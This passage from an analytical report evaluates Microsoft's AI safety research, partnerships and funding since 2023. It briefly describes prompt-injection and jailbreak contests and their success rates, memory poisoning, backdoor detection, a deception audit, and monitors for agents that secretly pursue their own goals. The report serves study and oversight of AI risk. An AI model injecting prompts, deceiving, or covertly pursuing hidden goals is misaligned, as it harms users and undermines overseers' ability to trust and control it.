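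The collected attacks still worked against newer models. They succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 32% of the time on a Meta model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, against which attacks in older benchmarks had succeeded less than 5% of the time. Combining defences helped most, and in the second phase nobody beat the full set when it protected GPT-4o-mini. But the organisers had changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which change helped. Outsiders can't rebuild the full set because Microsoft has not released its classifier. Nearly every attack aimed to send an email, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that do other work.

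Microsoft's researchers also studied how people use AI, and the company reports that knowledge workers who used generative AI for a task tended to feel they did less critical thinking. This self-reported association doesn't show that AI weakened their thinking, because they may hand over tasks that need little thought. The study is still close to what the UK government meant by research on societal effects, and its finding is awkward for a company that sells AI assistants to offices. Microsoft's Tools for Thought team responded by working on designs that support reflection.

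### From papers to products

Research reaches Microsoft's engineers partly through the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the office chooses which new policies to write using evidence from red teaming, product reviews, incidents and new laws. It consults researchers, engineers and lawyers on the draft, while an engineering team builds tools and instructions to go with it.

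Some of the results are easy to trace. Microsoft's customers can now use spotlighting, a technique from its security researchers that helps a model distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text, and which the contest had also tested. The AI Red Team has begun working on backdoor detection and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for an assistant to remember. In its blog post *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft also points to RAMPART, a tool that turns the red team's findings into tests that developers can repeat whenever a system changes.

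Microsoft says its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before, which implies about 67 in 2024. This count doesn't measure research. Microsoft doesn't define an operation, so the term could cover both a brief check of a new feature and a long investigation that reveals a new kind of attack. The team tests novel, high-impact products, so the count should rise when Microsoft launches more of them, even if nobody learns anything new. Research results also have to reach people who can check them, and most red-team findings stay inside the company.

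The measurement research has had less effect on how Microsoft reports its own results. Microsoft says its tests of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to jailbreaks, prompt injection and other risks. It gives no rate, no point of comparison and no account of how it judged success, so by the standards of its own researchers, readers can conclude almost nothing from the claim.

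### Research on Microsoft's own models

Microsoft relied on OpenAI for frontier models in 2023 but now trains general-purpose models itself. One of them, a medium-sized reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1, moved from a private trial to a public preview in August 2026. Microsoft is therefore more directly responsible for alignment and control than it was at the time of Bletchley.

The 2026 transparency report covers the model's safety in a single paragraph, which contains no test results. The developers identified harmful content, risks from agents and misuse for cyberattacks as the main dangers, and released the model in stages. Microsoft's image generators get several pages, which describe five steps of testing for the first model and a manual review of more than 2,000 images for the second. This balance is odd, because a reasoning model that can support agents raises harder questions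 than an image generator.

Fogliato and colleagues published their deception audit in the same month as the public preview. They tested models from three other companies and none of Microsoft's. Choosing well-known systems made sense because they were studying the measurement itself, but the tool was ready and Microsoft had a new reasoning model to test.

Microsoft's policies address loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Early in 2026 the company updated its Frontier Governance Framework, its rules for the most dangerous capabilities, to clarify how it tracks that risk. Microsoft says the changes did not alter its operational policy. The research chapter of the transparency report, however, features no study by Microsoft's staff of how to keep a highly capable model under human control. The chapter includes only work the company chose to highlight,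 so such studies may exist.

Microsoft's record is stronger on interpretability. TaskTracker and the study of test awareness both use information from a model's internal activity. But they are narrow tools, each built to detect or change one thing, and are far from providing a general understanding of how a model reaches its decisions.

The AI division's *Copilot Usage Report 2025* analysed 37.5 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how use varied by device and time of day. It helps show where people may come to depend on Copilot, but it doesn't test whether the underlying model is safe.

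The scale of Microsoft's safety research is hard to judge because the company combines it with capability work, as it did in its five priorities of 2023. In 2024 it set up a laboratory called AI Frontiers to improve "capability, efficiency, and safety" together, and its account of the lab doesn't show how the work is divided among them. The research chapter of the 2026 report doesn't give the number of safety researchers or the share of computing power devoted to safety. OpenAI had disclosed such a share in 2023.

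## Work with other companies, governments and public computing schemes

Microsoft listed four outside collaborations in the research section. Two, the DEF CON event and the image-model study with OpenAI, were already finished. The other two, the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI, are still active. Microsoft has since added partners that it didn't mention in 2023, including public bodies in four countries and 18 university labs.

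### The Forum and other industry bodies

Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, sits on its board with one representative from each of the other five companies.

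Most of the Forum's output is written guidance on biological risk, cybersecurity and the rules companies set for their most capable models. Elsewhere in its Bletchley policies, Microsoft wrote that it was working through the Forum on a way for developers to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share this information, along with warnings about attempts to steal or tamper with models. In its annual report the Forum listed the kinds of information covered, but not how often members had exchanged any.

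In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to find and use. Microsoft endorsed the framework, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar scores, a check that Microsoft's own measurement researchers would insist on.

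The Partnership on AI's guidance on deploying foundation models was a draft for public comment when Microsoft cited it in 2023. Microsoft has kept working with the Partnership and, according to its 2026 transparency report, contributed to a September 2025 paper on detecting failures in AI agents as they happen. Microsoft didn't explain what it had contributed to either document, so outsiders can't separate its work from other members'.

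Microsoft co-chairs a group at MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The group is extending AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to languages and cultures in six Asian locales.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research. The Forum usually puts the fund at more than $10 million, and in the annual report it put it at $12 million.

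Microsoft's share of the $12 million is undisclosed. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. If the companies split their part equally, Microsoft gave less than $3 million, because the philanthropists contributed some of the total.

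The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the first, 12 recipients shared $4 million for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In the second, 11 recipients shared just over $5.2 million, an average of about $470,000 each. That is more than twenty times the $20,000 in credits that a typical documented AFMR grant provided.

The fund also fits the government's heading much better than AFMR did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second-round projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Nearly all of the titles concern risk, compared with about one in nine AFMR projects on the narrow count. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a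 computer.

The first round has produced at least two benchmarks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 322 questions to test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research, and has made them available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In December 2025 the Forum was still withholding those prompts while reviewers considered whether releasing them would be dangerous.

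The fund has become less independent since its launch. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally ran it with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers, as the Frontier Model Forum explained in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, whose board consists entirely of AI company staff, now manages money intended for independent research on those companies' models. Nothing in the list of grants suggests that the companies have steered the fund away from awkward subjects, but they are now in a better position to do so.

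The AI Safety Fund may have little money left to direct. The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, before running costs. On its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Frontier Model Forum says it plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects" and mentions no new donations.

### A laboratory trial

The Frontier Model Forum also makes its own grants, and Microsoft reports that it has supported the Forum's grants for laboratory research on biological risk. In June 2025, the Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large trial with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The trial was meant to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus.

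Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

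This is only weakly reassuring, because with nine successes in total, the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, though that gap could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error. The models also date from mid-2025, and those available in late 2026 are much stronger.

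Still, the trial produced a real finding about a serious risk, and the researchers published it after a planned review by biosafety and national security experts. Microsoft can take only a small part of the credit, because it was one of several funders, its contribution is undisclosed, and the trial included none of its models.

### Public computing

The US government runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and companies donate much of what researchers use. Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits. It had supported 38 grants, according to its 2025 transparency report. The average grant was worth about $526,000 if the grants used all the credits, and less if they didn't.

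In July 2023 Microsoft linked the pilot to independent research on AI safety, but most of the work it has publicised since is in fields other than AI safety. In 2025 it offered up to $3.5 million for drug discovery, materials and chip design. That year Microsoft and NAIRR also opened a "Deep Partnership" track, which gives researchers access to Microsoft Discovery, the company's platform for using AI agents in science. Microsoft lists materials science, sustainability, semiconductor design and biomedical research among the fields of the projects announced in early 2026.

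Some of the 38 earlier grants may well have been about safety. Cheaper drug discovery is a good use of public computing, but it is not research on the risks of AI. The newer track also introduces scientists to a Microsoft product, which gives the company a commercial reason to favour that track. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft still called the scheme a pilot and said it was providing cloud services, models and technical expertise.

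Neither of Microsoft's two offers in this area has a visible result. Microsoft had argued for opening NAIRR to universities in allied countries, but the decision belonged to the US government, and Microsoft's 2026 account of the pilot mentions no foreign access. Microsoft did give academics abroad access to models on its own cloud through AFMR, until that programme ended.

Microsoft also offered to help write governance practices for academics who study highly capable models. It names no group working on such practices among its 2026 research partnerships. The nearest match is an agreement with Singapore that covers "trusted access to frontier models", but Microsoft doesn't explain what that involves. Microsoft could have started a group itself, and was unusually well placed to do so because it was already giving models to more than a hundred institutions through AFMR.

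### Agreements with governments

Microsoft's newest partnerships are with public bodies that study AI safety, and they involve joint research and pre-release testing. In joint research, government and company staff develop better ways to test AI, which could improve testing across the industry without revealing anything about Microsoft's own models. In pre-release testing, government staff examine a particular Microsoft model before the public can use it and could find a dangerous fault.

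| Public body | Date of agreement | Joint research | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced 5 May 2026 | Testing under attack, including prompt injection and jailbreaks | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Announced 5 May 2026 | High-risk capabilities, safeguards, security of agents, chatbots in sensitive situations | Unclear |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | No date in Microsoft's 2026 report | Over-reliance on chatbots and emotional dependence on them | None described |
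| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | No date in Microsoft's 2026 report | Security of agents, safety in Southeast Asian languages, trusted access to models | None described |

The American agreement gives the government the most access. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do if someone gets past its protections. Research under the agreement builds partly on the AI Red Team's work on detecting compromised models, including the backdoor scanner.

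Google DeepMind and xAI signed at the same time as Microsoft, but two other rivals signed much earlier. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Microsoft's delay is partly excusable, since it then relied on OpenAI for its frontier models, and OpenAI already had an agreement.

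Accounts differ on whether the British agreement covers testing Microsoft's models before release. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes both the US and UK deals as pre-deployment testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says the agreements include testing its frontier models, but doesn't specify that this would happen before release. The British AI Security Institute's own notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, mentions only research on methods and on how chatbots affect people. It is therefore unclear whether British officials see Microsoft's models before the public does.

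These agreements arguably go beyond what Microsoft described in 2023. The research section mentioned no joint research with governments, and the new agreements are almost entirely about risk. The partners also have their own technical staff, who are harder to satisfy than readers of a policy document.

However, the four agreements are promises to do research, and so far Microsoft has published no findings from any of them in its announcements or its 2026 transparency report. In May 2026 Microsoft promised to share what it learns "as these partnerships progress", and a few months is too soon to call the lack of findings a failure. If Microsoft still hasn't published any after another year or two, the agreements will have added little to public knowledge, although private testing might still have made some products safer.

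Microsoft's support for the UK institute's Alignment Project is further along, because researchers have already received grants. The project funds work on making advanced AI reliably do what people intend, which is close to the narrower heading that Soares of MIRI wanted the UK government to use in 2023. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Microsoft pledged funding in February 2026, when the project had over £27 million available and awarded its first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, but the government did not give a figure for Microsoft. More than a dozen other organisations also support the project, so the total is little guide to how much Microsoft pledged.

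The government also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, applications were closed, and the AI Security Institute said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### The External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026 Microsoft's AI Red Team launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts. One funds research on AI safety and security at 18 university labs on six continents. The other is a network of specialists who will help the Red Team test systems where its own staff lack expertise, for example in a particular language or type of attack.

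At least two of the labs received $25,000 each. NYU (2026) announced a gift of that size to its Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term dangers of highly capable AI. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (University of Washington, 2026) reports the same amount for her Sociotechnical Safety Lab. If all 18 gifts were that size, the total would be $450,000, slightly less than an average second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund.

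The gifts are small, but unlike AFMR's credits, they can pay for a student's wages or a rival company's cloud services. However, Microsoft doesn't promise the labs access to any models in its announcement, so EXTRA doesn't replace AFMR.

The university labs are probably free to publish whatever they find. Microsoft says the gifts are unrestricted and that it doesn't want to direct research towards "product requirements or predefined deliverables", though it doesn't explicitly address publication. A lab that hopes for another gift might still hesitate to embarrass the company. It is much less clear whether the specialists may publish the faults they discover. Microsoft has not said, and they will work directly with the Red Team, probably on systems that the company has not yet released or fixed.
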